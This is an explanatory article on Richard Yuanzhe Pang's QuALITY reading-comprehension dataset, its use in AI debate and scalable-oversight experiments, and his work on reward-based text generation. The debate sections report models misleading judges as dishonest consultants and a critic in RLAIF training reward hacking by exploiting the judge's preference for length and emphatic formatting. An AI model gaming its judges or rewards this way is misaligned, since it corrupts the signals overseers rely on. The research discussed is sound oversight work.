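# Richard Yuanzhe Pang: the QuALITY dataset, its use in debate experiments, and language models trained on their own feedback

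## Pang's career and how the QuALITY dataset was built

Richard Yuanzhe Pang is a computer scientist who works on language models. He is the first author of QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long articles. Other researchers later used it to study whether debate between AI systems helps people supervise them. Most of Pang's own research is about how to train a model to write well when the main guide is a score.

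Pang earned two bachelor's degrees, in mathematics and computer science, at the University of Chicago, and did research on text generation with Kevin Gimpel there and at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. He then did a PhD at New York University under He He and Kyunghyun Cho, spending two summers at Google during that time. From October 2022 to July 2024 he was, on and off, a visiting researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group. He defended his dissertation, *Learning from Rewards in Text Generation*, in June 2024. His homepage, last updated more than two years ago, on 25 September 2024, lists him as a research scientist on Meta's Llama research team, working on post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

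Pang also wrote the NLP Community Metasurvey, published in 2023, with ten co-authors. It asked researchers in natural language processing about their opinions, so its results aren't evidence of his own.

A few terms recur in his work. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, more specific set of data. A reward is a number that scores a model's output, and developers train the model to raise it. Asking a person to score every output is slow, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of outputs, developers fit a reward model to those judgments, and the language model trains on the resulting reward. The judgments often take the form of preference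 pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected).

### How a question got into QuALITY

In 2021 most of the best language-understanding models could read only a few hundred words at a time. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!") to test models that could take in a whole article. They thought the main existing test, NarrativeQA, fell short because its questions came from people who had read summaries of books and film scripts, its answers averaged under five tokens, and free-text answers are hard to score fairly. QuALITY's questions are multiple-choice with four options, and the people who wrote them worked from the articles themselves. Pang, Alicia Parrish and Nitish Joshi contributed equally. Pang managed the project with Parrish and made the data-collection interface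 with Jana Thompson.

The team used only texts under a Creative Commons attribution licence or a looser one, at least 2,000 tokens long and at most 6,000 words. Most are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, largely science fiction and mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest are articles from the magazine *Slate* and a small amount of other non-fiction. About 40% of the Gutenberg texts ran over the limit, so the team truncated them and checked by hand that each cut fell at a reasonable point. The texts average 5,159 tokens, and the longest has 7,759. The team also tried transcribed conversations, but dropped them after a dozen because the question writers struggled to write difficult questions about small talk.

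Suppose a writer receives a story in which Orrin, a ship's engineer, tells his captain that the fuel is running out because a valve is leaking. There is no leak. Much later, the reader learns that Orrin's brother is stranded at the nearest station, and has to connect this to Orrin's report. The writer asks, "Why does Orrin report a fuel shortage?" and offers four answers: a valve was leaking, he wanted the ship to stop where his brother was, he had sold some of the fuel, or he was covering for the navigator.

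The team recruited writers on Upwork, a freelancing site. It paid 37 of the 169 applicants to do a trial task and hired 22. Fifteen of these had degrees in English, literature, philosophy, creative writing or education, and eleven had taught English or literature. Two writers each wrote ten questions for every passage. They earned $12.50 per passage, plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions: most readers agreed with the writer's answer, most rated the question answerable and unambiguous, and most people working under a time limit got it wrong. The first two conditions kept writers from earning the bonus with questions that were hard only because they were vague. On average, 4.2 out of every ten questions earned the bonus. The writers worked in three rounds and received detailed feedback after each.

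The time limit was part of a stage the team called speed validation. The team recruited 45 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, selecting them with a reading test that 148 people took. Five annotators answered each question. They first read the question and the options with the article hidden, then pressed a button that showed the article for 40 seconds, long enough to skim it or search for a keyword. After the article disappeared, they had 5 seconds to choose an answer, and a blank counted as wrong. To check that annotators were trying, the team included one easily searchable question in each batch of ten, and annotators got 83.8% of those right.

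For the Orrin question, a timed annotator would probably search for "fuel", find the scene with the captain, and choose the leaking valve. Suppose three of the five annotators choose the valve and two choose the brother.

Annotators from the same pool also answered questions with no time limit. They read a whole article and answered all twenty of its questions, which took most of them 50 to 60 minutes. Three readers answered each question in the training portion, and five answered each question in the development and test portions. After every answer, the reader also judged whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the passage was needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting. Suppose Orrin's story is in the development portion, four of the five readers choose the brother, and all five judge the question answerable.

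The majority answer then became the official label. The team kept a question only if one answer had more than half the votes and most annotators had rated the question answerable and unambiguous. That left 6,737 of 7,620 questions, or 88.4%. The majority's answer differed from the writer's in about 4% of cases. Orrin's question passes. Three of five timed annotators missed it, so it goes into QuALITY-HARD, the half of the dataset that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds per question, and its writer receives the $1.20.

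QuALITY-HARD has 3,360 questions. Fiction produced more of them than journalism did:

| Source | Articles | Questions kept | Share labelled HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 285 | 5,038 | 54.7% |
| *Slate* | 66 | 1,156 | 40.0% |
| Other non-fiction | 30 | 543 | 26.2% |

The whole process cost $9.10 per question, including the money spent on questions that the team threw away, which comes to roughly $61,000.

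Timed annotators answered 39.5% of the writers' questions correctly in the first round and 58.4% in the last, and Pang and colleagues attribute the rise to better search strategies. If they are right, the same question could have been labeled HARD more easily in an early round than in a later one.

### Scores in 2021 and since

Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The best original baseline scored 55.4% on the test questions, compared with 93.5% for people. On QuALITY-HARD, the best model scored 46.7% and people scored 89.1%. These scores are now out of date, but how they were obtained still matters for interpreting later work with the dataset.

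The best model, DeBERTaV3-large, received only about 300 words of each article, made up of the sentences that a retrieval program scored as most similar to the question. Pang and colleagues had fine-tuned the model first on RACE, a set of about 88,000 school-exam questions on short passages, and then on QuALITY's 2,523 training questions. They measured human accuracy by taking the majority vote of three new annotators on a sample of 367 questions, so the figure is probably a little higher than a single reader would get.

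DeBERTaV3-large scored 43.3% when given only the question and the four options, without the article. The options contain clues to some of the answers, which is a problem for any later experiment that depends on someone being unable to see the text. Longformer, a model built for long inputs, scored lower even with the article (39.5%). The 38-point gap between machines and people was therefore weak evidence about long-document understanding itself, since the models of the time were getting so little out of the text.

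That changed quickly. In *L-Eval*, a suite of tests for long inputs, An, Gong and colleagues (2023) measured a long-input version of GPT-4 at 82.17%, though on only 202 questions that they had selected and altered. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) got a more reliable figure in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* by giving GPT-4o the full text of the articles in the development set and asking it all 2,086 questions. GPT-4o got 91.2% right, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 81.0%.

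GPT-4o's 91.2% can't be compared directly with the human 93.5% because the two figures come from different questions. The development answers are also public, unlike the test answers, so a model may have seen some of them in training. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have followed. Three careful people voting together disagreed with the official label on 6.5% of the sampled questions, and some of those labels are presumably wrong. QuALITY therefore has little room left to measure improvement as a straightforward reading test for models that are given the article.

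Researchers have continued to use QuALITY for other purposes, often withholding the article. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models on the articles and then rewarded them for answering questions from memory. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it also reinforced false statements in the chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. In multiple-choice checks on QuALITY material, the models' recall of such statements rose by 5.66 points on average, compared with 0.47 for false statements about questions outside the training set. The experiment assumes that the models had not seen the articles' content in pretraining. That is doubtful because the stories have been free online for years, but the comparison between the two groups of statements depends less on this assumption.

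*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) uses the 115 development articles to test whether a small set of added weights can store a document. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), which studies AI judges that favour their own answers, uses QuALITY because human annotators have already established which answers are correct. Pang also co-wrote *SQuALITY: Building a Long-Document Summarization Dataset the Hard Way* (2022), a summarization companion to QuALITY.

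### Whether the questions need the whole text

Pang and colleagues told their writers that questions should draw on the entire passage, and concluded from their experiments that answering them requires reasoning over all of it. Their annotators mostly disagreed. They judged that a question needed a third of the passage or more in only 26.1% of ratings for HARD questions and 21.7% for the easier half. The most common answer in both halves was "a long paragraph or two".

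These ratings are noisy because people agreed little about how much they had needed to read to answer a question. The median Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.12 for these ratings, compared with 0.71 for the reading-comprehension answers. The 26.1% figure is therefore not a reliable measurement of the questions, though noise alone probably would not produce ratings like these in a dataset of questions that required the whole text.

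An and colleagues came to a similar view when they prepared their subset. They found that extracted paragraphs were enough to answer most of the questions, and they corrected or deleted some that had annotation errors, but they give no count for either. To get questions that needed the whole document, they had to write their own, such as how many words the story contains. That question tests access to the whole text but hardly tests understanding of it.

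Two results in the original paper seem to suggest the opposite, but both reflect how hard the relevant passage is to find or recognise, and neither measures its length. A program that always picks the option whose words appear most often in the article gets 26.6%, barely above chance, so the right answer is not just the one that repeats the text. In the speed test, people with a search function failed on half of the questions. The passage explaining Orrin's motive, for example, might be two paragraphs long, and the question about it is HARD because nobody would think to search for "brother".

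Pang and colleagues had a more direct argument. They used the correct answer as the search query, to pull out the best excerpt they could, and their models still reached only 78.3% on the development set, 15 points below people. They took the shortfall to show that excerpts are not enough. It could as easily have been the fault of the models reading the excerpts, and later evidence favours that explanation. Laitenberger and colleagues split each article into chunks of up to 100 tokens, ranked them by similarity to the query, took the best ones up to a fixed budget, and put them back in their original order. No correct answer guided the search. Accuracy on the development set went as follows:

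| Text supplied | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 74.1% | 68.2% |
| 1,000 tokens | 81.7% | 73.1% |
| 2,000 tokens | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| 4,000 tokens | 88.9% | 79.0% |
| Full article | 91.2% | 81.0% |

With 1,000 tokens, about a fifth of an average article, GPT-4o beat the best score the 2021 models reached when the correct answer was used to choose their excerpts, though those excerpts were shorter. With 2,000 tokens, it came within five points of its own full-text result. Some of the 74.1% in the first row must come from the answer options alone, given how well a much weaker model did without any text. Laitenberger and colleagues did not test GPT-4o without the text, so the share is unknown.

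Answering QuALITY questions also seems to take more than finding one paragraph. The 500 tokens in the table are several excerpts that may come from different parts of the story, and the full article still adds 17 points. The order of the excerpts matters too. At 2,000 tokens, the same method scored 82.8% when the excerpts were sorted by relevance, almost four points lower than when they were sorted by position. Many questions seem to depend on a few separate passages and their order, which is a weaker requirement than needing the whole text. Still, someone who has never seen the article has trouble checking an answer alone, and the debate experiments relied on this difficulty.

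## How debate experiments used QuALITY and what they found

Pang did not co-author any of the debate studies described here, though some of the researchers who did had helped build QuALITY. The studies are about scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. RLHF depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, and if they can't, training teaches the model to produce answers that only look right.

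### Why QuALITY suits debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a solution in 2018. Two equally capable debaters argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge chooses between them. Developers would train the debaters to win. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best way to win should be to tell the truth. To test this, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge cannot work out alone.

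QuALITY supplies such questions if the debaters can read the story and the judge can't. This arrangement is called information asymmetry, and it doesn't require the debaters to be cleverer than the judge. On the question about Orrin, the engineer who reports a fuel shortage, one debater argues that he wanted the ship to stop where his brother was, and the other argues that a valve was leaking. Both quote from the story. The experiments use only two of the four answer options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

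The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

Debate also requires wrong answers that are plausible enough to defend. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recommend QuALITY partly for this reason. On other question sets, they found that models often gave up when told to argue for a wrong answer, which makes judging trivial. A long story, by contrast, usually contains a quotation that makes the wrong answer look right.

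### Two null results in 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, using a draft version of QuALITY. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, adding one to three snippets of the text as evidence. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their side. The 194 judges, recruited on Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds with the passage. They rotated through three conditions: the passage alone, with both sides' snippets, and with both sides' snippets and arguments.

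Judges did worst with the passage alone and best with the passage and snippets. The arguments didn't help. Clicking a snippet took judges to its place in the passage, so for the Orrin question a good snippet would have led them straight to the paragraph about his brother. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

Each writer had argued without seeing the opposing case, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to rebut the arguments. This time sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgment. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the passage and snippets, 72.8% when the arguments were added, and 72.2% when the counter-arguments were added as well.

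Judges could abstain, and those figures come from an incentive scheme that made abstaining worthwhile only below 60% confidence. When the team raised the threshold to 75%, judges got 66.7% right without arguments and 64.7% with arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant under either scheme. Sixteen judges might not be enough to detect a small benefit, but these judges did slightly worse with the arguments. Poor writing doesn't obviously explain the result either, because raters gave a sample of the arguments an average score above 7 out of 10.

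### Positive results once the story was hidden

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let judges read the passage. Nineteen people at New York University acted as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. The experiment used only QuALITY-HARD questions on which every untimed reader had picked the official answer. The question about Orrin would not have qualified, because one of its five readers chose a different answer.

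Judges gave probabilities, and their score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability they finally put on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who reaches 90% on the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25. One who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1, and one who puts only 10% on the right answer scores below −3. The formula rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging a debate until the whole story has come out. On average, human debates revealed 3.5% of it.

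Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. Their scores averaged −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, so in consultancy they would have done better by reporting 50% confidence at the start. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time, often by withholding decisive evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

The comparison is imperfect because the team started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the pool of debaters changed in between. The difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04).

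When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges answered 78% of questions correctly in debate and 80% in consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it was defending the wrong one, but only 74% of the time if it was defending the right one. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted was material it had already used, compared with 3% for human debaters.

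Khan and colleagues got a positive result with model debaters. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a second copy without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds. They capped transcripts at 900 words in both debate and consultancy, so that debate would not have an advantage just because the judge had more to read.

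| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

A much weaker model had scored well above chance on QuALITY's four-option questions without seeing the articles. But with two options and a well-chosen wrong answer, the judge scored 48%, about chance, so it was apparently neither remembering the stories nor finding clues in the options. The human figures are rougher, partly because the 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions and the 88% from 47. Khan and colleagues also did not test people who could read the story, but took that estimate from the original QuALITY results.

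They also ranked debaters by how often they persuaded the judge. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, since training would push models towards persuasiveness.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained a model to debate. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of earlier debates. The model then debated copies of itself, producing two alternative speeches for the same side at a given turn. They labeled the speech that left the judge more confident in that side as preferred, and trained the model on these pairs with a variant of DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which needs no separate reward model. They did not use the official answers in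 this training signal.

On 433 QuALITY-HARD questions, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before self-play. Training consultants in the same way did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The consultant became more repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

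### What changed between the null and positive results

Michael and colleagues suspected three causes for the difference from 2022. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, and their judges could ask questions but could not skim the story. The researchers did not test any of these causes separately.

Later experiments are evidence against the explanations based on questions and length. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether debates were fixed or they could intervene after every round. Extending debates to six rounds didn't help model judges, and weaker judges got worse after the second round. Arnesen and colleagues found one-turn debates as useful as two-turn ones. All these tests used model debaters, though, and skilled people might make better use of a long exchange.

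Debater skill matters, since human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments were less accurate when weaker models argued. But low skill is a poor explanation for the 2022 results, because raters scored the writing highly. It may not fully explain GPT-4's failure in 2023 either. Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges used the same GPT-4 model, without picking the best of several arguments, and debate still beat consultancy. The prompts, judges and questions differed from those in the 2023 experiment, and nobody has isolated which of these changed the result.

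That leaves the hidden story as the most plausible cause, but none of these teams repeated the 2022 experiments with only the passage removed. Debate also had much less to add in 2022, because the judges without arguments already had snippets chosen by both sides. In the later studies, the judges without debate had either no help or a one-sided adviser.

Taking this into account makes the results look more consistent. Khan and colleagues ran a version in which debaters could only quote, and the model judge did better than when it read quotes and arguments together. It did worst when it read arguments without quotes. This fits the 2022 results, in which snippets helped but arguments did not.

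Arnesen and colleagues further separated the features of debate that might make a judge more accurate. A judge who heard one consultant was right 68% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72% when the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the results were averaged, to 75% when the judge saw both consultants' speeches together, and to 77% in debate, where each side could answer the other. Most of the gain over consultancy therefore came from hearing both sides. Refutation, which is central to the original argument for debate, added at most about two points.

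### The judge's handicap is artificial

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it artificial to limit the judge by hiding the story. They object that a supervisor can usually read whatever an AI system has read but may lack the skill or knowledge to judge it, and that hiding a story from a capable reader is a questionable substitute for that lack. They ran debates on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and models of varying strength as judges.

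Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but its results were more mixed against a more demanding baseline, in which the judge simply answered the question. On QuALITY and two other tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. It never matched the performance of a judge who could read the text. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than when they answered directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so its result has little bearing on weak supervisors.

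Kenton and colleagues also point out that consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. When they let the adviser choose which answer to defend, it picked the right one on 88% of the hidden-text questions, and its judges were more accurate overall than judges of a debate in which one side could choose. But when the AI chose the wrong answer, debate judges were much better at noticing. Those cases matter most for training, because a judge who approves the error would reinforce it.

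Pang also co-authored GPQA (2023), short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", a test on which non-experts lack the expertise to answer reliably, so experimenters don't have to hide anything from them. Its lead author, David Rein, also worked on two of the debate studies above. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives GPQA's main figures. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions. People with or pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, nine points above chance, despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access.

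GPQA is harder to use for debate than QuALITY because the debaters have to know the science. Khan and colleagues tried it with GPT-4, which scored under 40%, and thought the debaters knew too little to argue persuasively. Models have improved a lot since then, so they probably now know enough.

### Debate without a hidden text in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported debate experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The judges were members of the public with no specialist knowledge, and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each judge chose between two statements, read one debate, and chose again. The team balanced the judges so that about half started with a mistaken view of the general topic.

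Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, but it also finished higher, though 57.6% is not far above guessing. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% on those questions had a *p*-value of 1.0, so it doesn't support that claim.

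Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so there were fewer mistakes for debate to correct.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal asked whether debate could supply better reward labels. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge marks it correct or incorrect. That mark would be the reward in training. The judge sees the whole problem, and neither the solver nor the critic has to defend a position it disagrees with.

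Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, compared with letting the solver argue alone, and made no difference in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In the three pairings that improved, the share of bad solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Rebuttals again added nothing, and a single critique gave almost all the benefit.

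In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues added a critic to the training itself. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judges outputs in place of people. They aimed to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving the output in the way the reward was meant to measure. They trained one Gemini model both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, and a smaller model acted as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

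Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The two-point gain from adding a critic is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability. On a task with no answer key, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

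The result comes only from mathematics, and it depended on restricting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that even with a limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Limits of up to 150 words kept training stable but leave the critic little space to explain a subtle mistake.

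## Training text generators from rewards, and how rewards go wrong

Debate is meant to give better judgments of a model's output, and Pang's own research is mostly about the next step, training a model on a reward. In his dissertation, *Learning from Rewards in Text Generation* (2024), he notes that developers normally train a text generator to give high probability to texts that people wrote, but evaluate it by the quality of the texts it writes itself. Pang wants to train the generator directly on a reward for its output, and he names three obstacles. Rewards can be expensive to obtain, they can be so sparse or so poor that the model hardly learns, and the model can find undesirable ways of raising them, which is called reward gaming. The dissertation deals with the first two obstacles, and Pang and his co-authors took up reward gaming in a separate paper.

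### Style transfer and the trouble with a single score

Pang had already encountered misleading scores as a student in Chicago, when he worked with Kevin Gimpel on style transfer. Style transfer means rewriting a sentence in another style, or with the opposite sentiment, while keeping the rest of its meaning. Researchers usually had no matched pairs of sentences to compare a system's output with, so they ran a classifier on the output and counted how often it detected the target style.

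Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, showed that this accuracy score is misleading on its own. They used an existing system to turn a complaint from a Yelp review, "the host that walked us to the table and left without a word", into praise. After half a pass through the training data, the system wrote "the food is the best and the food is the", and accuracy was 87%. After seven and a half passes, the output mentioned a host and a table, but accuracy had dropped to 58%. Choosing between the two versions by accuracy would therefore have favored the earlier one, despite its nonsensical output.

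Pang and Gimpel added two measures. Semantic similarity (Sim) compares the average word vectors of the input and the output, with more weight on rare words. Perplexity (PP) is a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. They combined both with accuracy (Acc) in one score:

([100·Acc − 63]₊ × [100·Sim − 71]₊ × min{[97 − PP]₊, [PP + 37]₊})^(1/3)

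Here [*x*]₊ is *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, so a system that does badly enough on any one measure scores zero. The perplexity term is highest at a perplexity of 30 and declines at lower perplexities, because extremely predictable text tends to be a string of stock phrases. The existing system had an accuracy of 0.818, a similarity of 0.719 and a perplexity of 37.3 on the Yelp data, which gives (18.8 × 0.9 × 59.7)^(1/3), or about 10. The similarity term, 0.9, is the lowest of the three because the system barely clears the threshold for preserving meaning.

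The combined score agreed with human raters on 258 of 300 sentence pairs. Pang and Gimpel had also used 300 human comparisons to set the thresholds. If those were the same pairs, agreement on new sentences would probably be lower.

They then changed the training to match the measures by adding terms to the loss, which is the number that training lowers. One term makes the system transfer a sentence to the other style and back, and penalises it for failing to recover the original. This term did the most to preserve meaning. Another trains the system on pairs of paraphrases, and a third makes its word choices more like those of a language model trained on the target style. They also added a second pair of discriminators, which are networks trained to tell transferred sentences from real ones.

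With all these changes, similarity on the Yelp data rose from 0.719 to 0.805 at the same accuracy, and perplexity fell from 37.3 to 29.0. Raters thought the new system preserved meaning better in 54.5% of comparisons and the old one in 2.5%. On a harder task, converting between Dickens and modern fiction, similarity rose from 0.728 to 0.768, but perplexity more than doubled, from 22.3 to 49.0.

Human-written answers did not solve the evaluation problem either. Other researchers had collected human rewrites of 1,000 Yelp sentences, so outputs could be scored with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference. Pang and Gimpel's best system scored 22.5, while returning the input unchanged scored 31.4.

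Pang went further in a short opinion piece, *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019), arguing that automatic evaluation was flawed because the field's tasks did not represent real uses of style transfer. In the Yelp task, for example, turning a complaint into praise changes what the reviewer said, so it's unclear how much of the meaning a good system should keep.

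### GOLD: learning from demonstrations

Text generators are usually trained with maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), in which the model learns to make each next token of a human-written text more probable. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, describe two ways in which this differs from how people use the model. MLE penalises the model for giving low probability to any human text, however odd, whereas users only need the text they receive to be good. Also, in training, the model always continues human-written text, but in use it has to continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes, a problem called exposure bias.

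Reinforcement learning would address both by letting the model write, scoring the result and adjusting the model. But a text generator has a vast number of possible outputs, nearly all of them worthless, and it can get stuck producing gibberish that never earns a reward. Pang and He's algorithm, GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations), avoids this by never letting the model write during training. It learns only from the human-written texts, and "off-policy" means that the training text comes from a source other than the model. For each token it changes the model's parameters in proportion to

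*π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) × *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) × ∇ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is the next token of the human text, *s*ₜ is the input plus the tokens before it, and *π* is the probability that the model gives the token. *Q* is the total reward from that token onwards, and ∇ log *π* is the direction of change that makes the token more probable. MLE uses ∇ log *π* alone.

The factor *π* comes from importance weighting, a standard correction for learning about one source of text using samples from another. The exact weight would be a product over all the tokens so far, where each term is the model's probability for a token divided by the human writers' probability for it. Pang and He found that this product made training slow and sensitive to its settings, so they kept only the ratio for the current token. The human writers' probabilities are unknown, so Pang and He treated them as constant and dropped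 them.

They tried three rewards. GOLD-δ gives every human text a reward of 1 when it ends, so *Q* is the same for all its tokens. The other two use a copy of the MLE model to estimate how typical each token is. GOLD-*p* adds up log probabilities, so a single improbable word can make the total very low. GOLD-*s* adds up the probabilities, so a text with an improbable word still gets credit for the others.

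Suppose a human-written summary of the story about Orrin contains the sentence "The engineer prevaricated." The model gives "engineer" a probability of 0.80 and "prevaricated" 0.05. A model computes a raw score for each token before converting the scores into probabilities, and for a token of probability *p*, MLE pushes the raw score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. GOLD-δ multiplies this by *p*:

| Token | Probability | Push under MLE | Push under GOLD-δ |
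|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| prevaricated | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

MLE pushes almost five times harder on the unusual word than on the expected one, while GOLD-δ pushes over three times harder on the expected word. GOLD-*s* widens that gap further. If the sentence ends there, *Q* is 0.85 for "engineer" and 0.05 for "prevaricated", so the pushes become 0.136 and about 0.002. In practice, Pang and He set a minimum weight of up to 0.2 so that rare words still had some effect on training.

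GOLD-*s* improved automatic scores on all four tasks they tried. ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference.

| Task | MLE | GOLD-*s* | Raters preferring GOLD-*s* / MLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions (BLEU) | 20.68 | 21.98 | 38.0% / 28.5% |
| News summaries, CNN/DM (ROUGE-2) | 21.28 | 22.09 | 37.5% / 24.5% |
| News summaries, XSum (ROUGE-2) | 22.08 | 22.58 | 35.0% / 21.5% |
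| German–English translation (BLEU) | 34.64 | 35.45 | not tested |

The gains are modest, and in a third or more of the comparisons raters saw no difference. For summaries, raters judged which was closer in meaning to the human-written summary, without seeing the article.

A clearer benefit was that GOLD models' output stayed good when they picked words at random from the most likely candidates. With an older question-writing model and a choice among twenty candidates, the BLEU score of the MLE version fell from 14.13 to 10.08, while that of the GOLD-*s* version fell only from 16.06 to 15.38. The drawback is that GOLD models assign low probability to unusual human texts. With the same question-writing model, perplexity on unseen human questions rose from 29 to 158. Pang and He accept this for tasks like translation, where one good output is enough, but concede that GOLD may not suit creative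 writing.

Raters also found that MLE questions got worse once they were longer than 14 words, while GOLD questions stayed about as good at any length. Pang and He credit this to GOLD training the model on text histories it produces itself, but in their simplified update the preceding tokens still come from the human text. A likelier reason is that a model that mostly picks safe words makes fewer early mistakes.

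Pang later corrected another part of the theory. In *Discussion of GOLD* (2022), a note based on conversations with Kyunghyun Cho, he explains that, contrary to the original paper, GOLD does not maximize expected reward. Treating the human probabilities as constant changes the objective, so that a text's reward counts only if the text appears in the training set. The update formula and the code stayed the same. The correction makes it easier to see that GOLD can concentrate on some of its training examples but has no way to discover a better text than people have supplied.

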